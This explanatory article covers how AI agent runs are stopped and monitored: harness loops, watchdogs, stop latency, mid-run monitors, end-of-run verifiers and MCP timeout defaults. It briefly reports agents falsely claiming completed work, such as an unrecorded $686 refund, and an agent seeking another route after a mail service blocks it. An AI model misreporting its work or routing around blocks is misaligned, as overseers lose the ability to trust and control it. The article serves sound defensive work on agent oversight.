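# Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a run: interrupts and watchdogs for stuck tools

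## What is an agent run, and what does it mean to stop one midway?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a shell command, a web search or a payment. Stopping an agent means ending this activity before it would end by itself, usually because the agent is stuck or doing damage, but sometimes because a person has changed their mind. This is harder than cutting off a chatbot's reply because the agent can leave changes half finished, such as a folder with only half its files renamed.

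### The loop and the program around it

The harness is the program around the model that sends it requests, runs the tools and decides when the work ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a text prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and then control returns to the user. A run is everything from the start of the task to that moment. It can contain hundreds of tool calls, and as Bolin points out, its main product is often the code it has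 changed on the user's machine.

(Bolin's word for a run is "turn". Anthropic, in the documentation of its agent toolkit, uses "turn" for a single pass round the loop, so a limit of ten turns means different things in different manuals.)

The model does not execute anything; the harness runs the tool calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness can therefore stop a run by not calling the model again or by leaving a tool call unexecuted, regardless of what the model outputs. The model cannot take back a call that the harness has already started.

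Joshi, who built a desktop harness and tested ten others by hand, divides the harness into several parts, though it looks like one program to the user. The user types and presses Stop in a window. A host process passes messages between the window and the engine, which runs the loop. A provider layer translates requests into each model company's format. The engine starts most tools as separate processes. A permission layer decides whether a call may run, a sandbox limits what a command can reach, and a transcript records what happened. Small command-line harnesses merge the host and the engine, but even there, one process usually handles the Stop key while another runs the command that is deleting files, so the stop request has to pass between them.

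Joshi lists several reasons a run can end: a normal finish, a person's Stop, a step limit (about 100 steps in his harness), a spending cap, a hook (a script that the harness runs at set moments), a final failure, a safety stop and a cap on output. Unless the harness records the reason, no one can tell afterwards whether the run finished or ended early. In Joshi's own harness, a model's reply once broke off with no stop reason, and the harness displayed and stored the fragment as a complete answer.

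Some of these limits are optional. According to Anthropic, its loop runs until Claude finishes on its own if the developer sets no cap on turns or spending. A cap also applies regardless of how far the work has progressed. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixes a login bug in four turns, and a cap of two would have ended the run just before the agent edited the faulty file.

### Where a run can stop

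In an invented example, a small firm tells an agent to email a reminder to each of the forty customers with an overdue invoice and to note in the ledger who received one. The run has five steps. A stop can come before any tool call or while the call is in flight, meaning it has started but not yet returned.

| Step | What the harness runs | Stop just before | Stop while in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
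| 1 | Read the list of invoices | Nothing has happened | Nothing has changed |
| 2 | Ask the bank's payment service who has paid since | Nothing has changed | The answer is lost, nothing has changed |
| 3 | Run a script that sends forty emails in sequence | No customer has heard anything | Some customers have the email, others do not |
| 4 | Mark forty customers as "reminded" in the ledger | Forty emails are out and the ledger shows none | The ledger is right for some customers only |
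| 5 | Nothing: the model writes its closing message | Only the report is missing | The report breaks off |

Steps 3 and 4 have effects, meaning they change something outside the agent. Each email has its own commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw the effect by itself. This is roughly when the mail server accepts the email. Stopping just before step 3 does no harm, but after a stop just before step 4, the next agent to read the ledger would conclude that nobody has received a reminder and send all forty again.

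In each step, the harness also waits for the model's reply. A stop during this wait is usually clean because the next tool call has not started. However, Joshi reports that some harnesses start read-only calls before the reply is complete to save a few seconds, and one reply can contain several calls that run in parallel. The harness also has to check for a stop before every tool start and every new request, because if it checks only once per step, a tool can start between the key press and the check.

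The points at which a harness can stop a run also depend on how the agent groups its actions into calls. If the agent sends forty emails in separate calls, one after another, a harness that checks for a stop request before each call has forty chances to stop. But if the agent runs one script that sends all forty, that is a single call, and once it has started, the harness can only act on the script as a whole.

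### Three kinds of runaway run

A runaway run is one that continues even though it is stuck, repeating itself, or doing harm. These conditions look different from the outside, and a detector for one can be useless for detecting another.

Suppose that in step 2 the payment service accepts the connection and then never answers. This is a hung call, which will never return by itself. The harness sends no new requests to the model, the model bill stops growing, and the transcript shows one call without a result. A slow call looks exactly the same until it returns, which makes it hard to choose a deadline (the time after which the harness stops waiting). The model can also go quiet, and Joshi warns that nobody can tell from the screen alone whether it is reasoning for a long time or its provider has stopped responding. When he tested his own harness in single-task mode with an unresponsive provider,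 the screen showed nothing for the first 300 seconds.

Now suppose the service immediately answers "try again later", and the agent tries again two hundred times. Every call returns promptly, so a timer that waits for a call to stall never goes off. The transcript shows the same call, arguments and answer repeating while the cost rises and the task makes no progress. A harness can count repeats, but it is easy to count them wrong. When an agent rereads a file that hasn't changed, some harnesses return only the word "unchanged" to save tokens (the units of text that users pay for). Joshi warns that the repeat check fires late if the counter doesn't treat that note as equal to the earlier result. He also describes a corner case in which a path through the code skips the step counter, so the run never reaches its limit.

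In the third case, the agent has misread a column, and the script in step 3 sends reminders to customers who have already paid. The run looks healthy by timing and variety, because nothing hangs, each email goes out promptly to a different address, and the mail server confirms it. Detecting this steady harmful action requires comparing the actions with the task, by checking who receives each email and whether they owe anything.

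Stopping late also has different consequences in each case. A hung call mostly wastes time, and repetition mostly wastes money, at least while the repeated call only reads data. When the agent is taking harmful actions, every further minute adds effects that somebody has to repair. In that case, the quantity to watch is stop latency, the time from the start of the trouble to the last effect of the run.

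### Pausing, cancelling, timing out, killing

People use "stop" for at least four operations.

Pausing a run suspends it and keeps its state so that it can resume later. When a run is cancelled, the harness stops sending requests and signals the tools to finish early. Cancelling depends on the tools responding to that signal. A well-built tool closes its files and exits, while a badly built one keeps running.

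A timeout ends the harness's wait for a command, but the command may keep running. When Joshi gave a command a three-second limit in his harness's single-task mode, the harness reported a timeout, but the command ran on and completed its side effect, and the run stayed open for 45 seconds. To end the work after a timeout, a harness has to kill the process, which means having the operating system end it, preferably along with any processes it started. Killing a process doesn't require its cooperation, but it leaves no chance to clean up and works only on machines the harness controls. If the email script has already handed its forty messages to a remote mailing service in one batch, killing the script recalls none of them. Joshi describes an alternative, which is to move a slow command to the background, keep track of it, and kill it only if someone presses Stop.

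The word "interrupt" causes more confusion than any of these, because a product that "supports interrupts" could offer either a planned pause or a way to cut off a task in progress. In several frameworks it means a planned pause. Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for building agents, shows a money-transfer tool that halts, sends the request to a person and resumes once they approve. The paused run never expires. LangChain uses the word the same way for its LangGraph framework, which saves the state and waits indefinitely. An approval gate like this works where a developer chose to put it, or where the model decides that it needs outside input. It can't halt a tool that misbehaves unexpectedly while running. In Anthropic's toolkit, by contrast, the interrupt function cuts off a task in progress. Messages that the task had already produced stay in the queue, and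 a program that does not clear them first will read them as the answer to its next question.

### The watchdog

Automatic stopping is much older than language models. Embedded computers, the small ones inside machinery, often run where nobody can reach the power switch or where a person would be too slow to act. Engineers therefore fit them with a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down towards zero. The program has to keep setting the counter back to its starting value. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog resets the processor. For a motor controller whose main loop must run at least every five milliseconds, the engineer sets the counter to five milliseconds. COMP15212 Wiki's *Watchdog*, a university course page, explains that a watchdog comes into effect only when something fails to happen.

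*Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer* (Copps, 1968) describes an early watchdog, a circuit named the Night Watchman. Every job had to check one register regularly for more urgent work, and the circuit forced a restart if nothing checked that register often enough. The circuit thus relied on checks that jobs already made in normal operation. A job could in principle get stuck in a loop and still check the register, and the designers added a separate circuit, the TC Trap, for the tightest such loop, a single instruction that jumps to itself. The restart first cleared the computer's outputs, including the commands to the engine and the attitude jets. The software then resumed its programs from restart points that they had marked along the way.

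*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes what happened without a watchdog on Clementine, a spacecraft that had mapped the moon and was due to visit an asteroid. On May 7, 1994, its data froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset worked, but by then the fuel was almost gone. The processor had apparently locked up with one or more thrusters firing, so the spacecraft was losing fuel while controllers saw only what looked like a hung program. The designers had foreseen runaway thrusters and written a software timeout for them, but it hung along with everything else. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the project had left unused over the lead software designer's objections. Ganssle reports the software team's caution that a simple watchdog might not have caught this failure either.

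His main conclusion is that a watchdog must be independent of what it guards, and that runaway code must not be able to reprogram the watchdog. He once saw a gauge crash while its radiation source was on. The watchdog closed the lead shutter, but the crashed code was still executing instructions and opened it again.

The watchdog's independence carries over well to agents, but its reset does so only in part. Resetting a processor returns it to a known state, whereas restarting an agent's harness does not undo the emails it has sent. A tool that sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running, will also keep sending it while emailing the wrong customers. For agents, "watchdog" has therefore come to mean any separate timer or monitor that acts when an expected sign of activity or progress does not arrive.

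### Who can trigger a stop

A person watching a run can stop it, and may recognise harm that no counter tracks. Joshi separates watched runs from unwatched ones, which a schedule or another agent may have started overnight.

The harness can stop a run through its step limits, spending caps and deadlines. It has the best information about calls and costs, and it acts within milliseconds. But if the harness itself hangs, its deadlines stop working, as Clementine's thruster timeout did. A separate monitor avoids this problem if it has its own way to reach the tools, but not if it can only send the harness a request to stop.

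The receiving system can also refuse the agent's requests. A mail provider can reject the twenty-first message in a minute, a bank can block a card, and an administrator can revoke the agent's password. These measures work even when the harness is unresponsive, but each covers only one service, and none of them stops the run. The agent receives an error message and may look for another way to send the remaining emails.

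## Why is checking the finished work not enough?

Instead of stopping an agent, its owner can let it finish and check the result, for example by testing the code it wrote, comparing the ledger with the bank statement, or having a second model read the record of the run. This after-the-fact verification finds many errors that nobody would notice during the run, but it can't start until the run ends, and by then the run's effects have already happened.

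| | Stopping mid-run | After-the-fact verification |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the agent is still calling tools | Once the run has ended |
| Evidence it has | The steps so far | Every step, the final reply and the state the agent left behind |
| Errors it can make | Ending a run that would have succeeded, or reacting too late | Passing failed work, or rejecting good work |
| What it can still prevent | Any effect that has not reached its commit point | The use of a bad result, but none of the run's own effects |

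### What a check at the end cannot reach

In the invoice example, if the payment service never answers in step 2, the run never ends and there is no result to check. Something has to end the run first, even if it is only a deadline. Research on finished runs has the same gap. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that wrongly report success, partly on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps. The study had to leave out 3,120 AppWorld runs in which the agent stopped partway without recording either success or failure, more than the 1,879 failed runs that remained.

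When a run does end, the check may come too late. Khan (2026) points out in *Stop Means Stop* that rejecting an action changes nothing once its effect is past the commit point. This also applies to a review after each tool call, which is the only kind the agent framework CrewAI offers.

Some recent tests of monitors take timing into account. If a monitor intervenes after the last action it could have blocked, *StepSafe* (2026) counts this as detection but not prevention. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an alert comes within a set number of steps after a coding agent starts to misbehave.

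### How many effects a stop lets through

A simple formula gives the damage from an agent that keeps taking harmful actions at a steady pace:

**harmful effects = effect rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the stop) + calls in flight that still complete**

Suppose an agent is removing duplicate customer records and deletes 2 valid ones every second. A monitor takes 20 seconds to detect the problem, a person takes 60 seconds to read the alert and decide, and the stop takes 5 seconds to reach the tool. Four more deletions are already under way by then and complete anyway. The firm loses 2 × 85 + 4 = 174 records. If the monitor stops the run without asking anyone, the firm loses 2 × 25 + 4 = 54. If nobody checks until the run ends after 30 minutes, the firm loses 3,600.

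The minute the person takes to decide accounts for 120 of the 174 deletions, while delivering the stop instantly would prevent only 10. So it makes sense for the monitor to pause the run before asking the person. The total then stays at 54 deletions however long the person takes, and the run can resume after a false alarm. This works only if the pause stops every tool.

How much a stop helps also depends on when the trouble begins. If the agent goes wrong only in the last minute of the run, it deletes 120 records before it finishes, and a stop that takes 85 seconds comes after the run has ended.

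A single call can have many effects. If the agent deletes the records through one script that the harness cannot kill, the formula's last term has to include every deletion the script has yet to make, and a fast monitor achieves almost nothing. For a hung call with no effects, the formula gives zero because it doesn't count lost time. A single large payment to the wrong account does unacceptable harm on its own, so the control has to act before the call, as an approval gate does.

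### What a monitor cannot know yet

One argument for waiting until the end of a run is that more evidence is available then. A mid-run monitor has to predict the outcome from only the first part. Researchers usually score such predictions by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.0. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), one language model monitored another as it answered difficult research questions on the web. The monitor scored 0.680 halfway through the runs and 0.806 at the end. The agent's own stated confidence scored 0.560 halfway through, barely better than chance, and 0.933 at the end.

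Scores like these can also make a monitor look better than it is, because they mix easy and hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these failure rates scores 0.900 across the twenty runs without reading any of them, but it cannot predict which attempt at a given task will fail. When the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In their simulations, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once that score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

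A weak monitor stops runs that would have succeeded. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) replayed 425 finished coding runs, so they already knew that 306 succeeded without a stop. They tested three versions of GPT-5.6 as monitors, and their percentages imply that each version stopped more successful runs than failing ones. The version that caught the most failures stopped about 29 of the 119 failing runs and 32 of the successful ones. Their own small monitor, trained on the outcomes of past runs, stopped only about 3 successful runs but caught just 6 failing ones.

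Correcting the agent instead of stopping it carries a similar risk. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 to warn an agent or undo its last action. On a set of questions that require several lookups, one model's success rate fell from 64% to about 38%, because the corrections disrupted runs that it would have completed. They calculate that correction helps only if the agent's failure rate without it exceeds *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failing runs that correction rescues and *d* is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so correction could help only an agent that failed more than about 82% of the time. That agent failed about 89% of the time, and its success rate rose by 2.8 points in the full test. Where corrections ruin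 more runs than they rescue, Vasudev and colleagues consider it more effective to let several runs finish and choose the best.

All of these studies are about whether an agent will complete its task, which is harder to judge midway than whether it is doing harm now. An observer can see that the agent has just deleted a valid record without predicting how the run will end. Stopping a good coding run also loses only a solution, whereas failing to stop a bad deletion run loses 2 records a second, so the owner of a customer database can accept many more false alarms.

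Runs may also contain more evidence of errors midway than current monitors use. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But the study looked back at runs already known to have failed. A live monitor has to pick out the contradiction from many harmless oddities without knowing that the run will fail.

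### What end-of-run checking catches and misses

A checker that runs after the agent has finished has time to be thorough. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that operate websites and tested it against human judgment in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It first lists criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. The checker gives a score for how well the agent worked and a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right but meets a login page it cannot pass gets a good score and a "no".

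The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested the checker on 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from the company. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs. At least two outside annotators labelled each of the other 106, first without seeing the checker's verdict and then after seeing it.

The checker passed only 1% of the failed runs in the in-house set and 8% in the outside set. Two older checkers, in their original versions, passed between 22% and 60%. The 8% is probably the better guide, because the lead researcher had used the in-house runs while refining the checker. The checker also caught failures that people had overlooked. After reading its reasons, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task was done, nearly all from success to failure. Some may have deferred to it, but it did find details that are easy to miss, such as a brand name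 the agent had copied as "Caron" instead of "Cardon".

Its main weakness was strictness. It rejected about 31% of the good runs in one set and 32% in the other. Wrongly rejecting finished work usually does less harm than wrongly stopping a run, because the work still exists and a person can overrule the verdict. However, the side-effect pass finds an unwanted purchase only after the agent has made it.

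A checker that reads only the finished work can miss faults in how the agent produced it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into otherwise correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. In one kind of fault, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check, so its reply to the customer is the same as in a correct run. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged many of these runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added four false promises to replies, and the model caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts.

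Confident wording can also mislead a checker that reads the whole run. Advani describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 when the database has no record of it. Such false claims made up 45% of failures in simulated airline tasks and 48% in retail. None of the five language models that Advani tested as checkers scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a simple detector based on word statistics found 72% of the false claims and the best language model found 13%, though half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

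Looking at what the agent changed is more reliable. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the exact state of the application agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 finished tasks, while a language model agreed with them on 95. But a program can check only what somebody thought to specify. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked maintainers of software projects to review agent-written code changes that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

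The thorough checker in *VeriCUA* (2026) makes tens of tool and model calls for each run, about ten times as many as a simple checker, so it suits finished work better than a live run. It also gives no verdict on a requirement when the recording holds no evidence about it.

### Which failures need which method

An agent that is stuck on a hung call or repeating itself needs to be stopped mid-run. An agent that keeps taking harmful actions needs the fastest stop available, or an approval gate if even a single action would be unacceptable. Checking the finished work is the right method for work that looks normal throughout, such as a plausible but wrong code change or a refund that the agent only claims to have made.

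A stopped run needs verification too, because stopping an agent doesn't show what state it left behind. The harness may even present an unfinished run as finished. In one part of a benchmark that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the harness rather than an agent produced the final answer in almost half of the runs, and the benchmark scored that answer like any other.

Someone also has to count the effects before reconciling the interrupted work. In the deletion example, when the person's stop reaches the tool, the harness has received confirmation of 170 deletions but no result for four other calls. Khan found that such calls can still take effect after a framework has reported the run as cancelled. The harness's log therefore can't show whether those four records still exist, and somebody has to look in the database.

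## How can a watchdog tell a hung tool from a slow one?

Before ending a silent call, a watchdog has to determine whether the tool is hung or only slow, which it can never do with certainty. Knowing what causes calls to hang makes this easier.

### Four ways a call can hang

The most avoidable cause of a hang is a command that waits for someone to type. For example, a package installer may print "Do you want to continue? [Y/n]" and wait for an answer. If the harness passes on output only after a command ends, the question never reaches the model. Git, the version-control program, can also hang by opening a text editor when the agent saves a change without a description. A harness can prevent many of these hangs by connecting the command's input to an empty file. The program then reaches the end of its input immediately and usually exits with an error that the model can act on.

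The second cause is a program that is not supposed to exit. For example, an agent that has built a website runs a command to start a test server so that it can view the site. The server prints an address and then handles requests until someone shuts it down. The server is working correctly, but the harness is waiting for it to finish, so the agent never opens the page.

A dead network connection is harder to notice. Suppose a tool requests a report from a remote database and the database machine loses power. No closing message arrives, so the connection still looks open to the tool. Many programs will wait indefinitely unless the programmer has set a limit. The operating system can probe idle connections, but programs usually have to switch this on, and Linux by default sends the first probe only after two hours.

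In the last case, the command has finished but the harness is still waiting. Harnesses often collect a command's output through a pipe, a channel between two processes, and read until the pipe closes. A pipe closes only when every process that can write to it has exited or closed its end. Suppose a setup script starts a logging program in the background and exits two seconds later. The logging program inherits the script's end of the pipe, so a harness that reads until the pipe closes will wait for as long as the logging program runs. Sending the logging program's output to a file avoids this.

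### Why silence cannot settle the question

Suppose a database call has returned nothing for 90 seconds. The database may be sorting a large table and about to answer, or the connection may be dead. The harness has received nothing in either case, so a rule based only on what it has received can't tell them apart. Waiting another second changes the odds slightly but leaves both possibilities open.

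This problem also arises in distributed systems, where computers cooperate by exchanging messages. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) deals with systems that have no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation can take. In such a system, nobody can reliably tell a crashed process from one that is only "very slow". Chandra and Toueg therefore gave each process a failure detector, which lists the processes it suspects have crashed and is allowed to make mistakes.

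Distributed systems researchers describe failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed. Accuracy limits the mistakes it makes about processes that are still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone. As *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out, a "paranoid" detector that permanently suspects every process is complete. The equivalent harness would kill every call as soon as it started. A harness with no deadline never kills a healthy call, but it never ends a hung one either.

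Chandra and Toueg outline a detector that works well in practice. Each process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If the message is late, the detector adds the process to its list of suspects. If the message then arrives, the detector removes the process from the list and allows it more time in future. In many real systems, this time eventually becomes long enough that the detector stops wrongly suspecting at least one working process. *AllConcur* (2016), which describes a method for keeping a group of servers in agreement, similarly says that delays in practical systems have limits, so a detector can be accurate with high probability.

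This theory carries over to tool calls, except that a harness can't resume a killed command the way a detector can remove a process from its list of suspects. Chandra and Toueg mention an older system, Isis, which forced any wrongly suspected process to crash, so its detector never appeared to applications to make a mistake. A harness that kills late calls works the same way. But if a harness reports a timeout while the command keeps running, as Joshi's did, it gives the model a false account of what is happening.

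Second, the theory covers processes that crash, but a program waiting for a keystroke is still running. If a separate part of the program sends the signs of life, they will continue while the program waits.

Chandra and Toueg also require that a wrong suspicion not make the system do anything incorrect. If the detector keeps failing, the computers may never reach a decision, but they will not reach contradictory ones. By the same standard, a mistaken timeout should only delay an agent. A harness that resends a payment because the first attempt was late fails this standard, since both payments may go through.

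### What each signal shows and misses

The simplest signal is a total deadline, which counts from the start of the call. It catches all four kinds of hang, but it doesn't take into account anything that happens during the call, so it also ends a software build that has one file left to compile. Joshi warns that time a computer spends asleep can count toward the deadline, so closing a laptop for an hour could use up a ten-minute limit while nothing was running.

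An idle deadline counts from the last output and restarts whenever more arrives. A build that prints the name of each file can run for an hour under a two-minute idle deadline, while an installer stuck at a question times out after two minutes. But output is not always a reliable sign of progress. Some backup programs print nothing until they finish, and a program with a dead connection may print "retrying" every ten seconds forever.

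An idle deadline is hard to set for language models, because some reason for minutes without sending anything. According to Joshi, some harnesses treat about 30 seconds of silence as a failure, which suits only models that send text continuously. His own harness has separate limits for the wait before the first data and for gaps later in the reply. It allows more time for slow models and counts a provider's heartbeats as activity. As a result, a dead connection can go unnoticed for three to five minutes.

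Joshi tested these limits by placing a relay between his harness and a real model provider and holding back the data. When he stalled a reply for 60 seconds, the harness displayed a waiting message after about 21 seconds, kept the connection open and received the answer in all three runs. A 30-second limit would have cut off all three. But in single-task mode, the harness waited too long for an unresponsive provider and still had not stopped when the test ended at 1,000 seconds.

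The harness can also cause silence. If its window displays text too slowly, the engine may stop reading from the provider until the window catches up. Joshi warns that a carelessly written timer counts this pause as silence from the model.

A tool that has nothing to print can send heartbeats instead. If it sends one every ten seconds, a watchdog that tolerates two missing heartbeats can detect a crashed machine within about 30 seconds. However, a heartbeat shows only that a process is running, not that it is making progress. Programmers often send heartbeats from a separate timer, which continues while the work is stuck. It is better to send them from the loop that does the work, much as the Apollo computer's watchdog relied on checks that jobs made in normal operation. Even then, a loop that repeats the same failed step would still send heartbeats.

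A progress report shows how much work the tool has done, for example 40 files out of 200. If the number stays at 40 for ten minutes while heartbeats continue, the tool is probably stuck on one file, though that file may just be very large. Many tools can't measure their progress at all. The number can also rise when the tool is getting no closer to finishing. For example, if a downloader starts again from the beginning each time it loses its connection, its count of bytes received can grow for hours without the file ever being complete.

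The harness can query the operating system to find out whether the tool's process has exited, is using the processor or is asleep, and often what it is waiting for. This identifies some hangs immediately, but heavy processor use could mean that the tool is compiling a program or that it is stuck in an endless loop. When the tool runs on another company's server, the harness can't inspect the process.

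| Cause of the hang | Idle deadline | Heartbeat from a separate timer | Process state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command waits for a keystroke | Catches it | Misses it, because the timer keeps running | Often shows a process reading from a terminal |
| Server never exits | Catches it unless the server keeps printing | Misses it | Shows a process listening for connections |
| Network connection is dead | Catches it unless the tool prints retry messages | Catches it if the heartbeat uses the same connection | Looks the same as waiting for a slow reply |
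| Child holds the output pipe open | Catches it unless the child keeps printing | Stops when the command exits, which looks like a crash | Shows that the command has exited |

The signals work best in combination. When the idle deadline passes, the watchdog can check what the process is doing before it acts. If the command has exited, the harness can return the output it has to the model. If the command is reading from a terminal, the harness can kill it and pass the unanswered question to the model, which can rerun the command with the answer included. A process listening for connections can stay running while the agent moves on. If the process is waiting for the network, the check doesn't show whether it is hung or slow, and the watchdog has to rely on the total deadline.

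### Protocol rules and product defaults

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. The harness is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. The protocol's developers released the current version on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026), their announcement of the release, reports nearly half a billion downloads a month for the protocol's main software kits.

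The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the official specification, says that a client should set a timeout for every request, and that when the timeout expires, the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. Software development kits should let developers set a different timeout for each request. A client may restart the clock whenever a progress notification arrives, which makes the timeout an idle deadline, but it should also enforce a total deadline that no notification can extend. The specification doesn't say how long either deadline should be. In such standards, "should" means a strong recommendation, so a client with no timeout doesn't violate an absolute requirement.

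The Model Context Protocol (2025) had nearly the same timeout rule in its November revision, but the client cancelled by sending a message. In the current version, a client connected over HTTP cancels by closing the stream on which it expects the response, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, even an accidental one. The server may ignore a cancellation if it can't cancel the request, so the work may continue after the client stops waiting.

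Under the Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026), a client that wants progress notifications attaches a token to its request. The server may then send them at any frequency or not at all, so a client can't conclude that a tool is stuck just because none arrive. Each notification carries a number that must be higher than the last, and it can include a total and a readable message.

Because the number must rise, a server can't keep sending "40 of 200" to show that it is still working. But the specification doesn't require the number to measure completed work. A stuck server could comply by reporting the seconds since the call began, and each report could restart the client's clock, which is why the maximum timeout matters. The rule can also work against a healthy server in the middle of one long step, because it has no higher number to send unless it can divide the step into fractions.

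Coding agents have to turn these rules into specific time limits. For Codex, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists defaults of 60 seconds for each MCP tool call and 10 seconds for an MCP server to start. When Codex assigns the rows of a spreadsheet file to helper agents, each helper gets 1,800 seconds by default. The user can change all three limits. The tool-call limit covers every tool on a server, so raising it for a report that takes 90 seconds also raises it for a quick lookup on the same server.

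Codex, by contrast, runs shell commands in a simulated terminal by default, except on Windows, so a program can ask a question and receive a typed answer. When the model checks on a command in a background terminal without typing anything, it waits at most five minutes per check by default, but the command itself can run longer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate timeouts for starting an MCP server and for running its tools, both listed in Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. Users can also set the default timeout for shell commands, and the sample settings file in Anthropic's *Environment variables* sets it to 300 seconds. According to the same page, versions before 2.1.211 could misread numbers in scientific notation, so a timeout written as 1e6 (one million milliseconds, or nearly 17 minutes) could be read as 1.

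### Choosing a deadline

The operator of a harness can choose a better deadline if they know how long calls usually take and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that, of 1,000 recorded calls, 980 finished within 60 seconds, 8 took 60 to 300 seconds, 2 took 300 to 600 seconds, and 10 hung.

After 60 seconds, 20 calls have not returned, and ten of them eventually will, so killing a call then is as likely to be wrong as right. After 300 seconds, 12 are left and ten of them have hung, so a given call has an 83% chance of being hung. After 600 seconds, only the ten hung calls remain. A deadline at any of these times is complete in Chandra and Toueg's sense, because it ends all ten hung calls. The deadlines differ in accuracy, because the 60-second deadline also kills ten calls that would have finished, the 300-second deadline kills two such calls, and the 600-second deadline kills none.

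Now let *c* be the number of seconds of rework that each wrongly killed call costs. The total cost is the time spent waiting for the ten hung calls plus this rework:

- With a 60-second deadline, the cost is 10 × 60 + 10*c* = 600 + 10*c* seconds.
- With a 300-second deadline, it is 10 × 300 + 2*c* = 3,000 + 2*c* seconds.
- With a 600-second deadline, it is 10 × 600 = 6,000 seconds.

The 60-second and 300-second deadlines lose the same time when 8*c* = 2,400, so *c* = 300 seconds. The 300-second and 600-second deadlines lose the same time when 2*c* = 3,000, so *c* = 1,500 seconds. The 60-second deadline therefore loses the least time when rework takes less than five minutes, the 300-second deadline when it takes between five and 25 minutes, and the 600-second deadline when it takes longer.

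| What a wrongful kill costs | 60-second deadline | 300-second deadline | 600-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, to repeat a web search | **650 s** | 3,010 s | 6,000 s |
| 480 seconds, to repeat a test suite | 5,400 s | **3,960 s** | 6,000 s |
| 2,400 seconds, to repair a half-restored database | 24,600 s | 7,800 s | **6,000 s** |

A single deadline for every tool is therefore a poor choice, even if all the tools take equally long. The best deadline also depends on how often calls hang. If only one call had hung instead of ten, the best choice would change at *c* = 30 and *c* = 150, so longer deadlines would be worthwhile at much lower values of *c*. A harness that prevents hangs, for example by giving commands an empty input, can wait longer for the remaining calls.

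The example also assumes that a killed call succeeds when the agent repeats it. A test suite that needs 250 seconds will never finish under a 60-second deadline. The harness can avoid this by allowing more time at each attempt, as Chandra and Toueg's detector does after a mistake. With deadlines of 60, 120, 240 and 480 seconds, the suite finishes on the fourth attempt, after 420 wasted seconds. But their detector allows more time only after a late message shows that it made a mistake. A killed command can't send that message, so a harness that kills every late call has no evidence of which ones would have finished.

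### Killing a late command or moving it to the background

Instead of killing a late command, the harness can move it to a tracked background list, as Joshi describes. The model then gets control back on time, no work is lost, and a notice arrives when the command finishes. The harness can also use data on which late commands finished, and how long they took, to correct its deadlines.

In the example, moving commands to the background after 60 seconds removes the ten wrongful kills. The agent waits 600 seconds in total for the hung calls and has no rework, whatever the value of *c*. But this works only if the agent has other work to do. If its next step needs the result, it must keep waiting, and with a final limit of 600 seconds, the agent again waits 6,000 seconds for the ten hung calls.

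Background commands need their own limit. A hung command can occupy memory, lock a file or hold the network port that the next test server needs. A command that is only slow can also interfere, for example by rewriting files that the agent has started to edit. If a command is easy to repeat and changes nothing, such as a web search, killing it is better than moving it to the background list. The list suits long builds and test suites, and a test server belongs there from the start.

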